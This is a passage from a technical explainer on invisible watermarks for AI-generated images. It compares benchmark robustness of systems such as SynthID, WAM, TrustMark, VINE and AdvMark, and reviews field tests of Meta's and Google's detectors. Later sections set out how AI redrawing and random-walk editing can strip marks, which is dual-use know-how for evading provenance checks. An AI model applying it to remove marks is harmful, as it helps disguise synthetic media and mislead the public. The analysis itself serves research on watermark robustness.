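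When bit errors cluster in some pictures, a payload without error correction benefits because more pictures have no errors. A payload with error correction suffers because the damaged pictures have more errors than the code can repair. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a faint setting of TrustMark-P with the 61-bit code, they read 97.7% of bits correctly after JPEG compression. Independent errors would have given a payload accuracy of about 98%, but they measured 85%.

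Error correction can also cause false detections. TrustMark's own detector reports a watermark whenever it can repair the recovered string, but some random strings lie close enough to a valid one to be repaired, especially under the settings with few parity bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran each of the four TrustMark models on unmarked images, both untouched and after three mild edits. For 5.9% to 15.3% of images, depending on the model, the detector reported a watermark in at least one of the four versions. When they instead required 74 of the 100 bits to match an expected payload, they had no false matches on the same images.

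A reader who does not know what payload to expect can look up the decoded number. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes TrustMark's payload as a key for finding provenance records in a database. If a database holds a million records under numbers chosen at random from the 2.3 billion billion possible 61-bit values, a false reading has only about a 4 in 10 trillion chance of matching one of them. Finding a record is therefore strong evidence that the decoder read the number correctly, while a valid string alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

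### A separate output for detection

Most of the systems that Gowal and colleagues compared have only payload bits, so their detectors have to count matching bits. SynthID-O and Meta's WAM also have a separate detection score. Gowal and colleagues tested both methods on these two systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Under the harshest combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detection score found 98% of marked pictures, while counting its payload bits found about 92%. For WAM, the figures across all edits at random strengths were 91% and about 82%.

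A separate output is not necessarily better than counting bits. Video Seal also has one, but it worked so badly in the released models that Gowal and colleagues counted bits instead. A separate output also needs its own calibration on real pictures, because no coin-flip formula applies to it.

The main advantage of a separate detection score is that it works without a known payload. Gowal and colleagues assumed a single known payload whenever they counted bits, which suits a company that marks everything identically. A service with many customers would have to search all their payloads, which requires a higher threshold, or reserve part of each payload as a fixed signature. With a separate score, the service can use every payload bit to identify the customer, and it only needs to read the payloads of pictures that the detector has flagged.

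Using both tests could also lower the threshold for the search. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has to flag a picture first. If the two tests fail independently, a search over a million customers could then require 80 matching bits and keep the combined false positive rate below one in a million. The search alone would need 85 bits to do the same. But both outputs come from the same pixels, and often from the same network, so an unmarked picture that triggers one test may be more likely to trigger the other. A company would have to measure the combined rate on real pictures before relying on it.

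## Which ordinary edits does the mark survive?

A mark survives an edit if the detector's score for the edited picture is still above the threshold the company has set. Good marks usually survive edits that leave everything in place, such as compression, a colour filter or a caption. Cropping and rotation are harder to survive because they move the picture, so the hidden pattern is no longer where the decoder looks for it.

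### What each kind of edit does to the signal

The hand-made spread-spectrum mark is a useful example because its arithmetic is simple. It writes each bit as a faint pattern of pluses and minuses across the whole picture. With moderate noise, each bit had a margin of 5.2 standard deviations.

Compression mostly removes fine detail, along with any part of the mark stored in it. Blurring and shrinking have a similar effect because they average neighbouring pixels, so the mark's adjacent increases and decreases in pixel value cancel out.

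Colour edits change pixel values but leave the pattern in position. Brightening a picture by 20 levels adds the same amount everywhere, which cancels out if the pattern has equal numbers of pluses and minuses. Halving the contrast halves the strength of the mark but doesn't change its signs. Colour edits do more damage when they push many values past pure black or white, because the software cuts those values off. Converting a picture to greyscale can erase a mark stored in the differences between colours.

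Noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and most of it averages out over a whole picture. An overlay, such as a logo or caption, destroys only the part of the mark it covers. Covering a tenth of the picture lowers the hand-made mark's margin only from 5.2 to 4.9, but a mark that stored all of one bit in the covered area would lose that bit.

Edits can do much more damage together than alone. With the hand-made mark, either cropping the image to a quarter of its pixels or doubling the noise makes the decoder misread only about 0.5% of bits, provided it is given the crop's original position. Doing both reduces the margin to 1.3, and the decoder misreads about 10% of bits.

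### Losing the alignment

Now suppose someone trims one column of pixels from the left edge. Every remaining pixel is one place to the left of where the decoder checks for it. The pattern is random, so the shifted version agrees with the original at only about half the pixels, and the average comes out near zero. The decoder recovers the bits no better than chance, although 255 of the 256 columns are intact.

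A small rotation does nearly as much harm. Turning the picture by 1° around its centre moves the pixels in the middle of each edge by about 2.2 places. Only a small disc in the middle, about 4% of the picture, stays within half a pixel of its original position. Mirroring a picture also scrambles the comparison, although it destroys no information.

Designers can deal with shifts, crops and rotations in several ways. They can build the pattern from larger squares. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, a shift of one pixel still leaves seven-eighths of the picture under the right sign. But the pattern then has only 1,024 squares instead of 65,536 pixels, and people notice coarse patterns more easily. The decoder can also try many positions and angles until one fits, but this takes time and makes an unmarked picture more likely to match by accident. Or designers can include crops and rotations among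 the simulated distortions used in training, so that the networks can learn to handle them.

### Google DeepMind's benchmark

Researchers have called for common robustness tests since at least 2000. WAVES, a widely used set of tests that Bang An and colleagues published in 2024, covers AI redrawing as well as simpler edits. Gowal and colleagues call it relatively comprehensive but criticize it for leaving out several kinds of noise. They also found gaps in other evaluations. For example, the developers of Gaussian Shading, an in-generation watermark, did not test rotations or flips.

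*SynthID-Image* presents its own list of 30 basic edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, including flips, photo filters and added text. Human raters helped set the range of strengths for these edits, so that an edited picture would still look reasonable and show the same thing.

They then used eight systems to mark 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, at 512 by 512 pixels. They applied each edit once at a random strength within its range and once at its harshest setting. Each system used a single detection threshold for all the edits, set so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger it after the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each system detected. The last three columns are for random strengths.

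| System | Payload (bits) | All edits, random | All edits, harshest | Colour | Geometric | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WAM | 32 | 90.62% | 83.37% | 81% | 84% | 96% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 88.75% | 76.74% | 100% | 67% | 85% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 78.61% | 68.73% | 100% | 41% | 64% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 78.35% | 61.22% | 76% | 56% | 78% |
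| StegaStamp | 100 | 72.41% | 66.51% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70.06% | 60.11% | 75% | 61% | 22% |
| TrustMark-P | 100 | 66.25% | 54.15% | 79% | 38% | 23% |

(Systems that count matching bits often produce tied scores, which leaves a narrow range of possible results. The table gives the lower end.)

Noise, overlays and loss of quality interfered much less with detection. When these edits were applied at random strengths, every system detected at least 89% of marked pictures in each group.

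StegaStamp found nearly all its marks after colour changes, noise, overlays and loss of quality, but only 25% after geometric edits, and 15% at the harshest settings. Tancik and colleagues had trained it on slight changes of perspective, as in a photograph of a print, which probably did little to prepare it for flips or large rotations. Unlike StegaStamp, four of the other systems missed between 19% and 25% of their marks after colour edits.

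SynthID-O detected its invisible mark in 99.97% of marked pictures even after the harshest geometric edits. Its lowest detection rate was 98%, after the harshest combinations of edits. But it read only 89.5% of the payload bits correctly in those pictures, so a detector may recognise a heavily edited picture as marked and still fail to identify the customer from the payload.

SynthID-O's lead is large enough that it would probably still lead in a fairer comparison, but the margin is uncertain. Google DeepMind chose the edits and their ranges, and it used this kind of testing throughout SynthID's development. The other developers had trained their systems on different lists of edits. An independent list might include edits SynthID handles less well. Outsiders would also find the result hard to check, because SynthID-O is available only to partners. Google uses a different version on its own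 pictures.

The systems also differ in payload and fidelity. WAM carries 32 bits, and Video Seal 1.0 carries 256. Gowal and colleagues left every rival at its default strength, which put systems with fainter marks at a disadvantage and favored StegaStamp, whose mark was the most visible in their human study. SynthID-O had the fewest visible flaws in that study, so its robustness did not come from a more visible mark.

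Which method comes second depends on the test set-up. When Gowal and colleagues edited each picture at the size best suited to its watermarking model, WAM's score at random edit strengths fell to 82%, below Video Seal 1.0's 87%. SynthID-O stayed at 99.98%.

The overall scores also give every edit the same weight. Messaging apps compress many pictures, but few people turn them upside down, so 72% is not an estimate of the share of StegaStamp marks that would survive online. The false positive rate is also an average, so one edit could cause false alarms in 3% of unmarked pictures and the average over 30 edits would still be 0.1% if the others caused none.

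### Tests that make a mark look better

Many researchers test each edit at one fixed strength, such as a 90° rotation or JPEG at quality 50. They usually choose a strong setting and assume that a mark which survives it will also survive milder ones. Gowal and colleagues warn that this assumption can be wrong for neural networks, which may work after a 90° rotation but fail after a rotation of a few degrees. A 90° rotation keeps rows and columns straight, whereas a small one requires recalculating nearly every pixel.

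WAM detected 84% of its marks after colour edits at the harshest settings, but only 81% when the strength was random. The harshest settings were evidently not the most damaging for WAM, so the benchmark's scores for "worst" edits may not show the true worst cases.

Choosing a new threshold for each edit is a less obvious way to inflate results. Suppose only one in a thousand unmarked pictures scores above 60, but after blurring, one in a thousand scores above 50. Marked pictures score about 55 after blurring. A researcher who calibrates separately on blurred pictures can set the threshold at 50 and report that the detector found nearly all the marked ones. A detector in everyday use has no record of how a picture was edited, so it needs one threshold for all pictures. At 60, it would miss most of the blurred marks.

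Gowal and colleagues say that earlier work neglected this problem and so reported overly optimistic results. The problem arises only when researchers calibrate the threshold on edited pictures. A threshold from the coin-flip formula is the same for every edit, but it has the weaknesses of assuming fair coins.

### Spreading each bit across the picture

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SpreadMark*, looked for a common reason why learned marks are fragile. They marked the same picture twice, with payloads that differed in a single bit, and measured how widely the resulting change was spread. Their measure is

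Footprint = (1/*d*) · (Σ Δ_j²)² / Σ Δ_j⁴

where *d* is the number of pixel values and Δ_j is the change in value *j*. If every value changes by the same amount, the footprint is 1. If only a tenth of them change, all by the same amount, it is 0.1. All nine existing systems they tested had small footprints, so each bit depended on a small part of the picture.

Such a mark could plausibly be easier to damage, but Song and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, not a demonstrated cause. The nine systems also differ in design, payload and strength.

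SpreadMark brings back the hand-made mark inside a neural system. It gives each bit a fixed random pattern that covers the whole picture and adds these patterns to an ordinary learned residual. To read the mark, one network removes as much of the original picture as it can, and the decoder compares what is left with each pattern. A conventional neural decoder runs alongside it as a fallback.

Song and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for an idealised version. The chance of misreading a bit is at most

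exp(−*D*²/2)

where *D* is the margin in standard deviations, calculated as for the hand-made mark. The proof assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to the secret patterns. Added noise meets that condition, but a crop or a blur does not, because it acts on the patterns along with the picture.

The experiments fit this distinction well. Song and colleagues marked pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with 30 bits and counted a detection when at least 22 bits matched, which gives a false positive rate of just under 1%. On 500 photographs from COCO, the results were:

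| Edit | SpreadMark | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 100% | 94% |
| Added noise | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 12% | 96% |
| Crop to 80%, then resize | 24% | 99% |

A blur averages away a pattern that changes randomly from pixel to pixel, and a crop followed by resizing misaligns it. Spreading each bit therefore didn't solve the hardest problem with ordinary edits. SpreadMark's main gains were against AI redrawing and one kind of deliberate removal. Its PSNR was about 30 dB, compared with 41 dB for TrustMark, so its pixel changes were typically more than three times as large.

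Song and colleagues' comparison of SpreadMark with other systems is less convincing. They detected only 64% of StegaStamp's marks in unedited pictures, whereas Gowal and colleagues detected all of them. Song and colleagues had retrained StegaStamp on 4,500 small pictures, which may not have been enough. For WAM, they used Meta's released version but detected only 3% of its marks after JPEG compression, while the Google DeepMind study found nearly all of them after edits that reduce quality. WAM's mark may have been fainter in the SpreadMark tests, where its PSNR was 49.7 dB, compared with 41.4 dB when Souček and colleagues measured it.

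### Combining marks to meet a specification

Only SynthID-O did well on every group of edits in the Google DeepMind benchmark, but the other systems had different weaknesses. In *Made to Measure*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) take advantage of these differences by putting up to three existing marks in the same picture. Their system, TAILOR, chooses from TrustMark, Video Seal and VINE, which was designed to withstand AI editing. The chosen marks all carry the same 100-bit payload, so the decoder needs to recover only one.

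The user specifies the edits that the mark must survive, the highest acceptable false positive rate, the lowest acceptable PSNR and a time limit. Li and colleagues have already measured how each mark performs at different strengths and how much the marks interfere with one another. A solver uses these measurements to choose the marks, strengths and order that should meet the user's requirements with the least change to the picture. TAILOR then tests this combination on the user's own pictures and corrects its predictions if the combination fails.

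That last step improved the results in one comparison. When Li and colleagues tried the solver's first proposal on real pictures, it met only 81% of specifications. Testing further proposals and correcting the predictions raised this to 95.5%. Measurements on one set of pictures evidently did not fully predict results on another.

Li and colleagues wrote 7,321 specifications in five groups. The table compares TAILOR with the best single mark for each specification, with that mark's strength tuned and a search for the right alignment added where that helped.

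| Edits in the specification | Best single mark | TAILOR |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, noise and similar | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 100% | 100% |
| AI redrawing and editing | 69.70% | 97.31% |
| Deliberate removal | 73.72% | 85.40% |
| Broad mixture | 23.45% | 98.34% |
| Average | 73.37% | 96.21% |

For ordinary edits, a well-chosen single mark met every specification, so adding more marks offered no benefit. TAILOR's whole advantage comes from the other three groups of edits. Those edits matter to many users, but the average of 96.21% does not show that surviving cropping and compression requires several marks.

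Searching for the right alignment raised the share of geometric specifications that TrustMark met from zero to 94.71%. The zero is compatible with TrustMark-Q's 41% in Google DeepMind's test, because a mark fails a whole specification if it fails any edit on the list. Much of TrustMark's signal had apparently survived these edits, but the decoder was misaligned with it. Some of the search methods also change how the encoder adds the mark, so the improvement may not come entirely from the decoder.

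The search adds few false positives because TAILOR divides the permitted rate among the attempts. With a 100-bit payload and a limit of one in a million, a hundred attempts would raise the threshold only from 74 matching bits to 78. Running the decoder a hundred times per picture is likely to be a bigger problem for a platform that checks billions of them.

### Detectors in everyday use

In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image, with an invisible watermark called Content Seal and a preview of a public checking tool. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* that Meta said the mark would remain when users "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture.

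Within days, Reuters tested the claim on 40 pictures it had made with Muse Image (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*). Meta's tool recognised all 40 originals, but failed to recognise 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

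Forty pictures are enough to show a weakness but too few to measure it precisely. If they were typical of Muse Image's output, the true failure rate for such crops would probably be between 40% and 70%. The test also doesn't show whether the crops destroyed the mark or whether Meta set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. Meta's earlier Video Seal also failed on large crops in Petrov and colleagues' tests, though Content Seal may use a different model. Meta's broad claim was not justified for crops of this size, which are common when people share part of a picture.

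Field reports on SynthID are more favourable, though they include fewer numbers. TNW reported that the mark in the fake McConnell picture survived screenshots and reposting. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) agrees with the laboratory results, although Ars Technica warns in the same headline that the mark does not solve AI misinformation. According to the article, Google announced that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos. If all of these were pictures that went through edits like those in the benchmark, and Google's own version missed 0.02% of them as SynthID-O did, about 20 million would go undetected.

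Several other field tests are better evidence about the checking tool than about the mark. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini chatbot to check a picture that the White House had posted on X, in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to be crying. Its reporters also uploaded an earlier version in which she was not crying, and a cropped and re-encoded copy to test whether the mark would survive. Gemini contradicted itself about one of the images. An edit that weakens the mark might produce a borderline score, but a chatbot can also misreport a clear score.

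In July, Lead Stories (2026) found good evidence of the second problem. Gemini failed to report the SynthID mark in a video known to have one, after someone uploaded an unmarked image earlier in the same chat. Nobody edited the video between the successful check and the failed one, so an edit can't explain the different results. Lead Stories suspects that Gemini mixes up the results of separate checks, and recommends starting a new chat for each item. OpenAI avoids this risk by offering its checker as a separate tool.

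## Does the mark survive when AI redraws the content?

Invisible marks often fail when a generative model redraws a picture, replacing some or all of its pixels with new ones. People redraw pictures for innocent reasons, such as turning a sunny street into a rainy one. Whether the mark survives depends on the mark and the model, and results for one editing model do not reliably predict results for another.

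### What a redrawing model keeps

A filter such as a blur computes each new pixel from old ones, so whatever remains of the mark still comes from the marked picture. A generative model usually converts the picture into a compact internal description, which records the layout, objects and main colours better than the fine detail. Many AI editing tools then mix random noise into this description and remove it step by step, which generates new detail. A lawn, for example, is still a lawn but has different blades of grass. An invisible mark lies mostly in the fine detail, and the model is unlikely to recreate it because it has learned to produce ordinary pictures, which do not contain the mark's pattern.

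*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* reports an experiment on 1,000 pictures. The researchers added ring-shaped patterns to the coarse, medium or fine detail, then compared edited versions of the pictures with and without the patterns. Editing mostly removed the medium and fine patterns but left the coarse ones largely intact. Some kinds of blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not, so surviving JPEG compression is weak evidence that a mark will survive redrawing.

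Upscaling and photo restoration can also replace fine detail, because they fill in what a small or damaged picture lacks. Learned compression goes further, because a neural network stores only a compact description of the picture and the recipient's software rebuilds the pixels from it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two such networks, which removed more than 99% of the marks from three of four watermarking systems. Newer marks survive this better. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) still detected at least 97.8% of VINE and TrustMark marks after a similar network had rebuilt the pictures. Gowal and colleagues also made SynthID robust to weak redrawing models of this kind, though they give no figures. Neural audio codecs raise the same problem for sound.

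### Why a small change is easy to hide

Zhao and colleagues prove that redrawing can defeat every possible detector if the mark is faint enough. They consider a model that adds random noise to its internal description of the picture and then rebuilds the picture from the noisy version. Let Δ be the total distance between the cover and the marked picture, *L* the factor by which the internal description shrinks or stretches that distance, and *σ* the strength of the noise. A detector with a given false positive rate (FPR) must then miss at least this share of marked pictures:

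Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − *L*Δ/*σ* )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The formula describes how hard it is to distinguish two overlapping bell curves whose centres are *L*Δ/*σ* standard deviations apart. With a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can find more than 9% of the marks if this ratio is 1, or 37% if it is 2. At a ratio of 4 the limit rises to 95%, so the guarantee is of little use to an attacker. When the marked content is closer to its cover, Δ is smaller, so less noise is enough to hide the mark.

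The guarantee depends heavily on the factor *L*. In the hand-made 100-bit mark, with a PSNR of 42 dB, the changes to all 65,536 pixels add up to a distance of about 520 brightness levels. Someone who added noise directly to the pixels would need about 520 levels of it on every pixel to reach a ratio of 1, which is twice the range from black to white and would destroy the picture. The guarantee is useful only if the internal description shrinks the mark much more than it shrinks the picture. Zhao and colleagues found this to be true of the marks they tested, but they have no practical limit on *L* that holds for all marks and pictures.

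The formula applies even to a detector that has access to the cover and the exact mark. Real detectors have less information and fail at lower noise levels. In the experiments, redrawing with a diffusion model also removed more than 99% of the marks from the same three systems. Removing StegaStamp's mark took much stronger noise, partly because its marked images differed much more from the covers, with a PSNR of only 28.5 dB.

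A second theorem shows that if the model can restore a noisy unmarked picture well, it can restore the marked version almost as reliably. The theorem does not guarantee that the model is good in the first place, and a model trained on photographs might well garble the small print in a document. Redrawing also changes the picture more than a faint mark does. Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of the marks made by the learned watermark RivaGAN while keeping the pictures above 30 dB, compared with 40.6 dB after marking alone.

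The guarantee is weak for marks that change the picture a lot. Some of these are plainly visible, but others change the content and still look natural. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern into a generator's starting noise, which produces a different but equally natural picture. A designer could also raise *L* by aiming a mark at changes that the internal description magnifies, though an attacker could respond by using a different model. The proof also doesn't strictly cover learned compression, because the amount of noise there can depend on the picture.

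A mark outside the guarantee can still be lost. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight marks tied to a generator's starting noise against five ordinary editing methods. Tree-Ring remained detectable in only 63% to 80% of edited pictures, and the other seven in at least 98.6%. After five edits in a row with one of the methods, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to 6%.

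### VINE: writing the mark into coarser patterns

AI editors tend to keep coarse patterns, so a designer can try to put the mark in those patterns, but people also notice them more easily. VINE, the 100-bit system introduced in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, tries to make such marks less noticeable.

VINE's developers could not easily put a real editor between encoder and decoder during training, because calculating gradients back through all the steps of a diffusion model can use too much memory. Instead, they trained VINE against several kinds of blur, which damage patterns similar to those that editing damages and take little compute to simulate. For the encoder they adapted SDXL-Turbo, an image generator that works in a single step, reasoning that a network trained to make natural pictures can hide a mark better. A second version, VINE-Robust, was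 trained further with a real editor, InstructPix2Pix, using a straight-through estimator to avoid the memory problem.

The same paper introduces W-Bench, a benchmark that compares VINE with eleven other systems. The table shows the share of marks detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% for five of them. "Same content" means a model added noise and rebuilt the picture without an instruction to change it.

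| System | PSNR (dB) | Same content | InstructPix2Pix, whole picture | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, one region | Turned into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 27.4 | 99.5% | 83.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 13.6% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 | 91.1% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 30.9% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 | 9.2% | 77.7% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 39.6% |
| VINE-Base | 40.5 | 91.0% | 96.3% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 25.4% |
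| VINE-Robust | 37.3 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 36.3% |

TrustMark and VINE-Base change the pixels by similar amounts, but VINE-Base survives far more often when a model redraws the same content, so where a mark is placed matters as well as its strength. MBRS also survives redrawing well, but at a PSNR of 27.4 dB its pixel changes are more than four times as large as VINE-Base's. Marks survive edits to one region more easily because the rest of the picture can stay unchanged. No system does well on video, where objects and the camera move and the process weakens both coarse and fine patterns.

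VINE's developers also measured how each part of it affects fidelity and survival. A simple encoder trained without blur had a PSNR of 38.2 dB, and 33% of its marks survived UltraEdit's whole-picture edits. Training with blur raised survival to 62% but lowered PSNR by 2.4 dB. Further training with InstructPix2Pix raised survival to 85% and lowered PSNR by another 4.6 dB. Replacing the simple encoder with the adapted image generator then raised PSNR by 6.1 dB, with survival at 87%. Most of VINE's advantage over a simpler network with the same training is therefore in fidelity.

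VINE-Robust's typical pixel change is about 44% larger than VINE-Base's, and its LPIPS is about twice as high (0.0063 against 0.0029). The adapted generator also makes VINE slower than the other systems and increases its memory use.

### AdvMark: two stages of defence

AdvMark is a newer defence, introduced in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that training both networks against every threat at once works badly. Training MBRS this way lowered its bit accuracy on unedited pictures to 94%. AdvMark instead starts from a trained MBRS model and handles different threats in two stages.

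The first stage deals with adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to cause decoding errors. It mainly trains the encoder to produce pictures that the decoder can read with a wide margin of safety. It updates the decoder only when the decoder's bit accuracy under attack drops below 95%. The second stage adjusts the pixels of each marked picture directly, without training any network, so that the payload better survives simulated distortions and redrawing. It keeps the PSNR at 36 dB or more.

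AdvMark's robustness to redrawing comes entirely from its second stage. Without that stage, it read only 54% of bits correctly after redrawing, which is close to chance. Without the first stage, it still read 88% correctly after redrawing, but only 50% after adversarial changes.

The paper's summary reports improvements of "up to" 29%, 33% and 46% against distortion, redrawing and adversarial changes. These are percentage points of bit accuracy, and the comparison is with weak rivals. AdvMark's lead over the best rival in each test is much smaller:

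| Test on photographs | AdvMark | Rival behind the reported gain | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99% | HiDDeN, 70% | MBRS, 98% |
| Redrawing | 87% | DADW, 54% | VINE, 74% |
| Adversarial changes, decoder known | 98% | DADW, 52% | MBRS, 82% |

The comparison with VINE must also account for message length, since AdvMark carries 30 bits here and VINE carries 100. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector needs 24 matching bits out of 30 or 66 out of 100. If bit errors were independent, it would find about 91% of these AdvMark marks and 97% of the VINE marks, so VINE would be easier to detect despite its lower bit accuracy. AdvMark's own 100-bit version allows a fairer comparison. It read 93% of its bits correctly after redrawing, at 38.9 dB, while VINE read 74% at 35.5 dB. AdvMark is better on both measures, but with seven wrong bits in 100, reading a customer number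 would still require error correction.

AdvMark achieved better fidelity than the systems that Chen and colleagues compared it with, but its robustness still involves trade-offs in fidelity and computation. Pixel Seal reached 48.9 dB on a different set of pictures, which corresponds to pixel changes about a third as large as AdvMark's. AdvMark's second stage also takes extra computation for every picture, including repeated runs of a redrawing model. The redrawing tests used two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, one of which was also used in AdvMark's optimisation, so they provide little evidence of how well the mark would survive newer editors.

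### Tests with newer editors

Wu and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026 with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor from 2025 that follows written instructions. For bedrooms and churches, the instructions changed the type of scene, for instance into a gothic cathedral. For general photographs, they changed the style or lighting, or added something small such as a butterfly. The table shows how many marks remained detectable at a false positive rate of 1%, which is ten times as lenient as W-Bench's:

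| System | Bedrooms | Churches | General photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 23.9% | 42.2% | 65.0% |
| TrustMark | 16.1% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SleeperMark | 17.8% | 33.9% | 75.0% |

VINE's large lead over TrustMark in W-Bench almost disappears here. The same three systems had survived 95% to 100% of edits by DiffusionCLIP, an older editor. Each group in the table had only 30 test pictures, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two editors is too large to be chance. Turning a church into a cathedral leaves little of the original, so losing the mark may not matter much. The loss of a quarter or more of the marks from general photographs is more troubling. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, also from 2026, concludes that marks persist "under standard editorial workflows". That may hold for cropping and compression, but a newsroom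 or advertising agency's workflow could now include an AI editor.

Wu and colleagues tried to improve detection by retraining the decoder on up to 3,200 edited pictures of bedrooms, but detection stayed between 15% and 23%. They conclude that the editor had erased the watermark information, so no decoder could recover it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because all 3,200 edits came from the same 50 pictures. The decoder memorised its training examples, and training on more varied pictures might have helped it detect the watermark in new ones.

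SafeMark changes the editor itself. It fine-tunes FLUX.1 Kontext to stay close to its usual edit while keeping the payload readable. The changes apply only to the last six of the editor's 28 steps, when the layout is already settled and mostly fine detail remains. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. The modified editor also preserved payloads that were not in its training data and seldom produced a mark in unmarked pictures, so it was not simply adding the same message to every picture.

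In most tests, SafeMark's edits looked almost identical to normal edits. The worst case was TrustMark on general photographs, where SafeMark softened brush strokes and streaks of rain, and the LPIPS distance from the normal edit reached 0.166. Giving more weight to the normal edit cut the distance to 0.062 and still left 98.3% of marks detectable.

An editing service could instead read the mark before an edit and write it back afterwards, but it would need access to the watermark's encoder and decoder. SafeMark needs only the decoder, and only during training. Either way, the service has to cooperate, and someone who wants to remove the mark can use another editor. Marks added during generation may depend less on the editing service. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its mark remained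 effective after Gemini 2.0 Flash edited the whole picture.

### Could any mark resist a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible, in text as well as pictures, whether the mark is made during generation or through faint changes to pixels. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly reducing quality. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes.

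They first observe that an attacker may not need to keep a particular picture. Someone spreading a false story about a politician in hospital can use any convincing picture of the scene. They then assume that the attacker can judge whether a new version is at least as good as the original. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes, each with a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good version to practically any other.

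If an attacker makes a long series of such changes and rejects any that reduce quality, the result eventually stops depending on the starting picture, and therefore on the secret key behind the mark. The detector will then flag it no more often than it flags an unmarked picture. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the attack fails about once in a thousand attempts. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

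Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise with the rule of thumb that "verification is easier than generation", so a model that can produce good work should also be able to recognise it. They expect the premise to become easier to satisfy as models improve. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise on text by comparing automatic judges with people on whether edits had reduced quality. The best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, scored about 77%. Over hundreds of changes, such errors can let quality slip or block useful edits. GPT-4o is now old, though, and judges have probably improved since.

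One objection to the second premise is that some requests have only one good answer, so any change makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody could watermark such an answer either, because a mark requires a choice between several acceptable outputs. This reply is sound, but the existence of many good outputs does not guarantee that small steps connect them, or that few enough steps are needed to be practical.

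Harel-Canada and colleagues found that after up to 1,000 changes to a text, language models could still tell which of two starting texts it had come from, in all 4,555 tests. This is good evidence against the claim that the changed text quickly becomes independent of its origin. It does not prove that the watermark survived, because a text can keep its subject and structure long after it has lost the mark. More directly, the attacks removed the mark only 26% of the time on average, or about 10% once people had checked that the text's quality was intact.

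Zhang and colleagues had more success in their own experiments. They lowered the average detection scores of three text watermarks below the usual threshold with only a slight loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4, but they averaged the quality scores over successful attacks only. They also report removing two image watermarks, including Stable Signature. Harel-Canada and colleagues didn't test images, where slow progress may be less of an obstacle because a redrawing model can replace all the fine detail in one pass.

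The argument is weaker when the particular picture matters. Someone who steals a photograph wants to sell that photograph, not another of equal quality, so they can accept far fewer changes. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee is more relevant to this case because it concerns results close to the original.

Weak watermarks can still be useful despite both results. Zhang and colleagues accept that such watermarks can trace exact copies and make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Gowal and colleagues also regard perfect security as impossible, and aim to make attacks by outsiders too costly to carry out at scale. They can keep the decoder secret and limit how often anyone may query it, which hampers trial-and-error attacks. These measures do less against redrawing, which needs no detector, although an attacker without one cannot confirm that the mark is gone. A public checking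 tool such as OpenAI's removes some of that uncertainty.

*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) points out that a redrawn picture can lose its original mark and gain one from the model that redrew it. A person who wants no mark must then find a capable model that does not add one, which is harder for casual users than for anyone able to run an open model. The new mark would lead an investigator to the last model that processed the picture, but not to the one that first made it.

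## Can the mark be made during generation without loss?

A post-hoc encoder has to alter a finished picture to mark it. An image generator can produce many different pictures from the same prompt, so its owner can hide a mark in the choice between them. Some marks of this kind come with a proof that they do not reduce image quality, but the proof depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice.

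A diffusion model starts from an array of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. In Stable Diffusion and similar generators, these steps work on a compressed version of the picture, and a final stage turns the result into pixels.

### Changing the generator's last stage

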